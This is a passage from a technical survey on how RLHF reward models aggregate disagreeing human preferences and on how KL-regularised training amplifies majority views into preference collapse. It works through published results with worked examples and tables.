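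How strongly people feel is harder to recover. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that comparisons can't always show which response is better on average. In their example, everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, although B is better on average only in the first. Repeating the question doesn't help if people always pick the response they value more, but it does if their choices become less consistent as the two responses get closer in value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, enough repetitions would reveal that person's values up to a constant.

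### The Borda count result

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when context is hidden, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of votes it wins:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}P(a\succ b)$$

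Here $m$ is the number of responses, and a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. The proof rests on the slope of the loss, which must be zero at the best fit. For every response $a$, this requires

$$\sum_{c\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\ne a}P(a\succ c).$$

The scores must predict the same total number of wins for each response as it received. A response with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, whichever opponents it beat. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

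Their example with three responses fits the question about car-free streets. Suppose one response supports expansion, one supports a trial, and one supports a further study. Of 100 residents, 60 rank them in that order. Another 30 prefer the trial, then the study, then expansion, and the last 10 prefer the study, then the trial, then expansion. Expansion beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the trial beats the study by 90 to 10. Solving the equations above gives the fitted scores, with the study's score set to zero:

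| Response | Borda count | Fitted score | Average value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.57 | 1.03 | 6.0 |
| Trial | 0.60 | 1.17 | 2.8 |
| Study | 0.33 | 0 | 2.0 |

The trial gets the highest score, and the fitted scores imply that 54% of residents prefer it to expansion, but only 40% do. Expansion is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select the Condorcet winner. If the developer drops the study, which only 10 residents rank first, the order reverses and expansion leads the trial by 0.405.

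The trial could still be a good choice, because all 100 residents rank it first or second. Expansion has the highest average value because its 60 supporters value it at 10 and the other residents value it at 0. If the supporters valued it at 4, its average would be 2.4 and the trial would have the highest average, but the votes and the fitted scores would be the same. Annotators could also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 supporters claimed to prefer the study to the trial, expansion would come first.

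Defenders of single rewards could argue that the context doesn't have to stay hidden, because a single reward model can score the same response differently for different users if they state what they want in the prompt. They could also argue that most disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches average value when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Opposing camps violate the same-distribution assumption because they disagree more about some responses than others.

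### One reward for several groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from groups whose members share a reward. Suppose 60 people pick A over B 90% of the time and another 40 pick A 10% of the time. The score gap between A and B would be 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. The pooled votes favour A by 58 to 42, so a single reward model has a gap of 0.32. This is off by 1.87 for the majority and by 2.52 for the minority, for whom the model also favours the wrong response.

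Their general result is a lower bound on this error:

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The vectors $\phi^*$ and $\phi_u^*$ are the parameters of the pooled reward and of group $u$'s own reward, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, and $D$ limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its scores. The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. The bound assumes that scores are a linear function of fixed features and that $\epsilon$ is positive. Chakraborty and colleagues then bound how far a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the best policy for the group. This second bound also grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

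They call this an impossibility result, but it sets a very demanding standard for the single reward. If two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can be ideal for both, even if the developer knows each group's reward exactly. A defender of the single reward would therefore reject each group's own ideal as the standard for a shared model. The theorem doesn't show that a pooled reward leads to a worse compromise than other methods.

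The experiments give more direct evidence of what the minority loses. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different instructions, and varied the groups' shares of the training data. They then measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group:

| Majority to minority in training | Majority | Minority | Both, counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
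| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had occurred by the time the minority made up a third of the data. Overall accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. If the last row's test set had the same 10:1 mix as its training data, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, about the same as with balanced data, even though accuracy for the minority is 28 points lower.

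### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues ask whether preference training at least gives people high value on average. Each person in their model assigns every response a value $u$ between 0 and 1, and picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. A large $\kappa$ means that people rarely pick a response they value much less. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\kappa$, which is unrelated to the KL weight.) Distortion is the highest average value that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations:

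$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\frac{\max_{\pi}\ \text{average value of }\pi}{\text{average value of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee less than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

A population that comes close to this bound shows why. Suppose people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, so that $\kappa=\log 99\approx4.6$. About 19% of people value response A at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81% value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A, and the majority picks it 39% of the time because they only slightly prefer the other responses, so every comparison splits 50/50. A has an average value of 0.19 and the other responses 0.08, but nothing in the pooled data distinguishes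 A, so a method can only guess. With many responses, it will almost always miss A and lose a factor of about 2.3 in average value.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which fits no scores. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Their analysis treats DPO as equivalent to RLHF. These are the bounds for $\kappa=4.6$:

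| Method | Policy may move anywhere | Policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | No known upper limit; can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

RLHF can do much worse in the second column because the reward model may learn mainly from comparisons with a response that the policy can rarely produce. Suppose 95% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while 5% value B at 1 and the others at 0. In direct comparisons, people choose A over B 70% of the time, but B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C only 5.1% of the time. If C appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C largely determine the fit, and B gets a higher score than A. Suppose also that the reference model produces A and B equally often and C almost never. The KL limit keeps C rare, so the policy moves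 its probability to B, whose average value is 0.05, compared with 0.21 for A.

One objection is that comparisons and the reference model do not differ this much, since developers usually sample candidates from the same family of models that they train. Gölz and colleagues leave the case of an exact match open. Their bound for RLHF does not hold when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four deliberately different responses, which are not independent, so this remedy for narrow candidate sets takes RLHF outside the conditions of the guarantee. Losing a worst-case guarantee does not show that the remedy does harm.

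Low distortion doesn't ensure diversity either. A policy can have the highest possible average value while one group gets nothing from it.

### Measuring a fitted reward model

**Accuracy by group** is the share of a group's comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The lowest figure shows how well the model predicts the choices of the worst-served group. Each figure needs to be compared with the highest accuracy possible for that group, because members of a group also disagree with each other. If every item splits a group 60/40, no reward model can exceed 60% for that group.

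**Calibration against vote shares** compares the probability that the scores imply, $\hat p=\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, with the share $v$ of people who picked A. In the example about expansion, the trial and the study, the fitted probabilities are wrong by about 14 points on all three pairs. With real data, part of the difference comes from having few judges. If ten people judge each 60/40 item, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to be wrong by 12 points on average. A researcher can correct for this by using squared errors and subtracting the expected sampling error on each item:

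$$(\hat p-v)^2-\frac{v(1-v)}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges. The average over many items then estimates the true squared error, though the estimate for a single item can be negative.

A more common measure is expected calibration error, which needs only one label per item. The researcher sorts comparisons into bins by the model's confidence in its choice, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size. A low score can hide errors on individual items. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 60% on each of the ten items in a bin, and everyone prefers A on six of them and B on the other four. The bin's calibration error is zero, even though people don't disagree on any of the items.

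Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, applied this measure to reward models trained on differing preferences. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, covering summaries, answers based on web searches, helpfulness, harmlessness and general assistance, and tested each version on the other datasets. Training on one source changed the scores in different directions and could lower accuracy on other sources. They also reported that better-calibrated reward models led to better-aligned language models. Each label was a single choice, so they did not compare scores with vote shares. Their proposed training method reweights the sources to learn what they share and reduce what is particular to each. It may improve calibration by removing differences that researchers studying diversity want to preserve.

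**Score gaps on contested items** show whether a reward model gives similar scores to two responses when people's votes are close. The gap should be near 0 for a 50/50 split, 0.405 for 60/40 and 2.20 for 90/10. A gap of 2 on a 60/40 item implies that 88% of people prefer the leading response, and optimisation can then amplify the error. Some developers rescale scores after training, so the researcher should also compare these gaps with those on items where people nearly all agree. Even a correct gap doesn't show whether the voters form two camps.

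**Agreement between reward models** trained on different groups of people shows how much of the groups' disagreement is present in the training data. The researcher trains one model per group and counts how often the models prefer the same response. The baseline is the agreement between two models trained on random halves of one group. If models from different groups agree on 80% of pairs and models from the random halves agree on 82%, sampling and training noise account for almost all the disagreement between the groups' models.

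Sources can also differ because annotators followed different instructions. HH-RLHF contains one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and one on both. The helpfulness model picked the more helpful response 72.6% of the time, and the harmlessness model 49.5%, no better than chance. They also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. A large difference between two reward models can therefore reflect a difference in what annotators were asked rather than a difference in their values.

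### Preferences stated in the prompt

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models adapt when the prompt reveals the context. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items contains four responses to the same task, which language models wrote in clearly different styles. The styles vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best fit of the four, then paraphrased the prompt twice. In one item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a safety workshop.

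A reward model that ignored these cues would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would be right on 50% of pairs and put the best response first 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models:

| Reward model | Correct pairs | Best of four ranked first | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
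| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The last column is useful only alongside the others, because a model that ignored the requested style would score 100% on it. The Skywork model, which outputs a score, does about as well with 8 billion parameters as a language model does with 235 billion, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. A separately trained reward model from the Tülu 3 project was right on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the score implied by the project's DPO model. Scores implied by DPO models may therefore respond less to what a user asks for.

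These results weaken the argument that one reward model is enough when the prompt includes the relevant context. Even the best models rank the requested response first only about half the time. But language models wrote all the prompts and responses. Automated reviewers checked the items, and the researchers inspected a fifth of them by hand. The benchmark also tests preferences about style, not values, and doesn't cover people who ask the same question in the same words but want different answers.

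Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examines opinions more directly by comparing reward models with demographic groups on controversial topics. The reward models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Using prompts to steer a reward model towards a target group's preferences did not fully correct this. Users' descriptions of themselves may therefore be even less effective than requests for a certain style.

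A reward model's mismatch with a group can also come from how the group's preferred responses are written. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models preferred confident answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Scores also depended on how closely the text resembled the style of particular language models. If a group prefers cautious answers, a reward model may have low accuracy for that group even when it has no bias against the group's opinions. A fair test needs responses that express different opinions with similar length, confidence and style. The preference for confident answers could also work against Overton pluralism by lowering the scores of responses that present several views.

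### Recording more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of values instead of one score. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

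where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible values. Both learn from ordinary pooled comparisons, without annotator codes, but they need results against several opponents. A 60/40 vote on one pair fits a small difference in means with little spread as well as a larger difference with more spread. Across many pairs, a response that divides people stands out because its results stay closer to 50/50, against strong and weak opponents alike.

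To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

the share of variation in value that depends on the response alone. For the simpler version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The models thus detected that the combined data mixed two standards, although nobody had told them which comparison followed which.

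The spread doesn't show who disagrees, and careless annotators can increase it just as opposing camps can. The model also treats the values of two responses as independent, so it doesn't record whether the same people like A and B. Offering both adds a lot of coverage if different people like each one, but little if the same people like both.

Developers could also use the spread to reduce diversity. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so that responses with uncertain value ranked lower. With the second version, the harmful response won on 13.4% of trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is a good result for safety, but the same rule would penalise a political or moral view because people disagree about it.

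A model with several rewards can record which people agree with each other. Chakraborty and colleagues start with a fixed number of reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps. In a test with 60 simulated annotators from two groups, the method placed everyone in the correct group after four rounds. Real people are harder to place because, unlike the simulated annotators, they don't follow one fixed instruction.

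This method needs annotator IDs and enough judgements from each person. It can't use HH-RLHF, which doesn't identify who made each choice. Suppose two groups disagree on one prompt in five, and on those prompts a person sides with their own group 70% of the time. Someone who makes 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, would see about four contested prompts, enough to assign them to the right group 78% of the time. Someone who makes 67, the median in Community Alignment, would see about 13, enough to assign them correctly 94% of the time. Small groups also provide little training data, since a group that supplies 5% of PRISM's comparisons would have only about 1,360 for its own reward model.

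The developer must then decide how to use the separate rewards to train a single policy. Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy at each step on the reward of the group that currently fares worst, which protects groups equally regardless of their size. They learned the rewards from two groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups. In three experiments, the second group's win rate against the original model was 8, 2 and 3 points higher with their method than with that single reward. Each test used only 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about 7 points, so the advantage remains uncertain.

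## Preference collapse and the rate at which it happens

Even with an accurate reward model, training can produce a policy that almost never writes a response that many people prefer. Researchers call this preference collapse, but published figures for it measure different things. Some compare the majority's share of the responses with its share of the votes. Others give the percentage of prompts on which a model keeps writing nearly the same response, or the speed at which a minority response disappears over repeated training. A model that gives the majority's preferred answer 98% of the time whenever the vote is 60/40 has severely amplified the majority, but a count of near-identical responses may not detect this if the model words each response differently.

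### How optimisation amplifies a majority

For one prompt, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the reward, as DPO does, and putting the result into this objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

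The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective improves only when $\pi$ moves closer to $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out this equivalence. Training therefore has a definite target, which may itself lack diversity.

If a share $p$ of people prefer A and the reward model is accurate, the score gap is the log-odds of the vote, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Comparing the target's probabilities for A and B removes $Z$:

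$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The target multiplies the log-odds of the vote by $1/\beta$. With a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the majority's share of the responses is:

| Vote | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
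| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the two-response result in the form $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that 20% of people prefer appears about once in a million samples.

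The same happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about reducing income inequality in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The population's effective number of answers is 3.2. If the scores are the logarithms of the shares and the reference model is neutral, the optimal policy's effective number of answers is 2.0 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1.0 at $\beta=0.1$.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response the reference model can write keeps a probability above zero. That guarantee is true but weak, because the probability could still be one in a million. The penalty does oppose collapse, because without it the best policy would always write the highest-scoring response,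 even if people preferred it by only 51 to 49. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. This explanation fits the table better, because a larger penalty gives less amplification.

Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that the penalty combines two different things:

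$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy term $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy move away from the reference model also lowers the reward for variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that diversity loss comes from the training objective itself, which specifies a collapsed policy, so a better optimiser would only reach that policy more exactly. The probability ratio between two responses grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of just 0.01 produces a ratio of about 22,000 to 1.

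### Collapse inherited from the reference model

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. So if people like two responses equally but the reference model rarely produces one of them, lowering $\beta$ can't raise that response's probability relative to the other's.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute preference collapse to the bias a policy inherits from its reference model. They show that, with a perfect reward model, standard RLHF matches people's preferences when $\beta=1$ and the reference model is neutral, but real reference models aren't neutral. Suppose the reference model writes A 99% of the time, but 60% of people prefer B. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy still writes A 98.5% of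 the time, so the response most people prefer nearly disappears. At $\beta=0.1$, it writes A 63% of the time, and at $\beta=0.05$ only 3%. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.081 would give the correct 40%, but the right value varies by prompt because it depends on people's preferences and the reference model.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias. Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that choosing the right divergence is a powerful way to preserve diversity when training on tasks with checkable answers. Both claims can be true, because a policy can keep more variety without matching people's votes.

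To remove the reference model's influence, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which rewards entropy instead of closeness to the reference model. For one prompt, the policy maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i-\log\pi_i).$$

At the maximum, $r_i-\log\pi_i$ is the same for every response, so $\pi_i\propto e^{r_i}$. A score gap of 0.405 between two responses then gives a 60/40 split under any reference model. Among penalties that depend only on the probability of the response, only the logarithmic one makes the policy match the preference probabilities, apart from added terms that don't change the optimum. Xiao and colleagues require this match only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

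The direct version failed on real text because an entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over meaningless strings, which far outnumber meaningful ones. With OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, token by token) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues then limited the entropy bonus to text whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere. They used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which presumably apply to each token, since no long reply has a probability that high as a whole.

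### Preference matching divergence

To test the method, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's:

$$p_{\mathrm{policy}}(y_1)=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)+\pi(y_2\mid x)},\qquad p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The preference matching divergence is the KL divergence of the policy's distribution over responses from the one the reward model implies, averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two match exactly. If the reward model implies a 60/40 split between responses A and B, a policy that splits 98/2 has a divergence of 0.42. Under complete collapse, the divergence is 0.51 if the policy always writes A and 0.92 if it always writes B.

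They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. In each row, the arrow leads from standard RLHF to the preference-matching version with the threshold that gave the lowest divergence:

| Model | $\beta$ | Divergence | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
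| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41% come from the first and last rows, which have different values of $\beta$. In these experiments, Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by $\beta$ before matching it, reasoning that the result may be closer to people's true reward. At $\beta=0.1$, this turns a reward gap of 0.405 into 4.05 and makes the policy's target 98/2. The result for OPT-1.3B therefore doesn't show that the policy came closer to the original votes, unless the gaps in its reward model were ten times too small to reflect people's preferences.

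The divergence also stays high after matching. A policy would score 1.57 if it collapsed completely onto a response that the reward model predicts only 21% of people would prefer. A policy that gave both responses equal probability would score at most 0.51 on any pair where the reward model predicts that between 10% and 90% of people would prefer a given response.

Response length probably explains much of this. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so at a perplexity of 5, ten extra tokens make a response about ten million times less likely. Xiao and colleagues found that their reference models' relative probabilities for a pair were very often close to 0 or 1, and suspect length as a cause. The measure can therefore indicate collapse when none has occurred. Suppose a policy supports car-free streets 60% of the time, always in the same short sentence,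 and opposes them 40% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely longer versions. The policy exactly matches a 60/40 vote on the issue, but the short sentence is 1,500 times as likely as any one longer version, so a pair with one of each scores 0.51, almost the same as complete collapse.

Reply length may also have helped the new method. The longest replies averaged 256 or 257, which suggests they reached a length limit. If most replies stop at the same length, their probabilities differ less, and the divergence can fall without any change in the opinions they express.

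The entropy column has a similar problem. An entropy bonus should raise entropy, yet the table lists lower values for all four matched models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the models concentrating on text above the threshold. The size of the figures suggests they are averages per token. If so, the longer replies in the first row have more total entropy, about 201 compared with 113. A researcher would have to sort the replies by opinion to find out whether minority opinions survived.

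Another objection is that the formulas describe only the optimum, which finite training may not reach. If a run at $\beta=0.1$ covers just a fifth of the distance to the optimum in log-odds, a 60/40 vote becomes 69/31, not 98/2. In the standard runs above, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 lowered the entropy of Llama-2-7B by only 12%, and the entropy of OPT-1.3B didn't fall. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but it doesn't change the optimum, so further training would increase the bias again.

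The amplification factor measures how far a model has moved toward preference collapse on prompts with known vote shares. It is the change in the policy's log-odds from the reference model to the trained model, divided by the log-odds of the vote. At the optimum it equals $1/\beta$. In the run that stopped early, it is 2 instead of 10. The factor is undefined for a 50/50 vote and unreliable when the vote is nearly even.

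### Choosing a different target

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. In their method, soft preference learning, $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy and $\beta$ the weight on closeness to the reference model. The optimal policy for two responses is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose that, of two responses, the reference model assigns 90% probability to A, and 60% of people prefer A. Standard training raises A's probability to 99.8% at $\beta=0.1$ and 93% at $\beta=1$. Soft preference learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ gives A 65%, much closer to the share of people who prefer it. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between its standard value and 1, because text quality fell as $\alpha$ rose further.

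One proposed explanation is noise in the data. The cited evidence is a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which may be random error. If 40% of annotators chose B by mistake, a policy that almost always writes A has corrected the mistake. Amplification is harmful only when the minority has a stable preference, so showing that a high amplification factor is harmful requires evidence of that stability, such as repeated judgements.

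Other methods change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely produces. If people like two responses equally and the reference model splits 99/1 between them, adding $0.1\times\log 99\approx0.46$ to the rarer one's reward gives a 50/50 policy at $\beta=0.1$. Their target spreads probability evenly over all good responses, which protects the range of views but would also turn a 60/40 vote into a 50/50 policy.

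A reward can produce any other proportions too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows that a reward of $\beta\log(\text{target}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes the target the exact optimum. With a 99/1 reference model, a 60/40 target and $\beta=0.1$, B's reward must be 0.42 higher than A's, although most people prefer A. A reward that corrects the policy's proportions therefore no longer measures what people like.

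*MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for matching a known target distribution, and counts how often each answer occurs in the model's samples. Counting works for survey answers, but free text must be classified first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the outcome's share becomes proportional to its reward. This requires rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

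A more basic objection is that a policy can serve people well without sampling in proportion to votes. Suppose 60 people want A, 40 want B, and each asks once without saying which they want. A policy that always writes A gives 60 of them the response they prefer. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time does so for only 52 on average, because $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. Proportional sampling does give each person who wants B a 40% chance of getting it, instead of none. A policy that presents both responses, or asks which one the user wants, might satisfy nearly everyone without matching the proportions.

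Proportions matter more when someone draws many responses, for example to simulate a survey. They also matter when a model attempts a difficult problem several times. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, and only the second works. Ten attempts include the second technique at least once 99% of the time if the policy keeps the 60/40 split, but only about 18% of the time if the split is 98/2.

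### The share of prompts that have collapsed

Amplification describes a single prompt. To summarise many prompts, a researcher can count those on which a model's responses have become nearly identical. Guo and colleagues report this collapse rate for the EvoPref experiment, defining it as the percentage of prompts with more than 90% template similarity. The median rates over 30 runs were 23.3% for DPO, 20.6% for ORPO, 14.1% for SMS-EMOA and 11.0% for EvoPref. EvoPref's median is 9.6 percentage points lower than ORPO's, which Guo and colleagues claim as a 47% reduction.

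They do not explain what a template is, how many responses per prompt they compared, or how they combined the similarities. These choices can determine the result. Suppose a model follows one template 98% of the time, and a prompt counts as collapsed only if all the sampled responses share a template. The prompt has a 96% chance of counting as collapsed if two responses are sampled, 82% if ten are, and 36% if fifty are. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of responses would avoid this dependence on sample size.

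The collapse rate also depends on which adapters the responses come from, because EvoPref outputs an archive of adapters. If Guo and colleagues drew the responses to a prompt from different adapters, the prompt would not count as collapsed even if each adapter repeated its own template every time. A user normally gets one adapter, so a fair comparison takes all the responses to a prompt from the same adapter.

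A template also concerns form, while people's preferences often concern content:

| Responses to one prompt | Template measure | Minority opinion |
|---|---|---|
| "The city should add more car-free streets," with and without "not" | May count as collapsed | Survives |
| Ten differently worded arguments in favour | Probably not collapsed | Gone |
| The same correct answer to a factual question | May count as collapsed | None to preserve |

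The collapse rate does not reflect changes in similarity that stay on one side of the threshold. Lowering similarity from 89% to 50% does not change the collapse rate, while lowering it from 91% to 89% on many prompts greatly improves the rate, even though readers would hardly notice the difference.

In their theoretical argument, Guo and colleagues use a second definition, under which a set of models has collapsed if it covers fewer than 70% of the distinct "preference modes". If their 50 prompt clusters stand for these modes, as they seem to assume, DPO has collapsed, with 67.1% coverage, and ORPO, at 70.0%, narrowly has not. They attribute the 70% threshold to an empirical analysis, but the section they cite describes the contents of the archives and does not test a threshold. A researcher who quotes a collapse rate from this work has to specify which definition it uses.

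For prompts on which people have voted, a count based on the votes would be more informative. One rule is to call a prompt collapsed if the policy gives the minority answer less than a tenth as often as voters chose it. The amplification formula predicts that, with a neutral reference model and $\beta=0.5$, only prompts with a majority above 92% will collapse. The cut-off falls to about 58% at $\beta=0.1$ and about 51% at $\beta=0.01$. The collapse rate therefore depends on how divided people are on the chosen prompts. At $\beta=0.1$, the same training method would have a collapse rate of zero on a benchmark of 55/45 questions and 100% on a benchmark of 65/35 questions.

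### The speed of loss over repeated training

Developers often train in rounds. They collect comparisons between the current model's responses, train on them, and sometimes use the resulting model as the reference model for the next round. The KL penalty then limits only how far the model moves in each round, and these movements accumulate across rounds.

Suppose the score gap stays at 0.405 and each round reaches its optimum. Every round multiplies the minority's odds by $e^{-0.405/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, they fall by a third each time and halve every 1.7 rounds. From an even start:

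| Round | Minority's share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 3.8% | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 0.06 |

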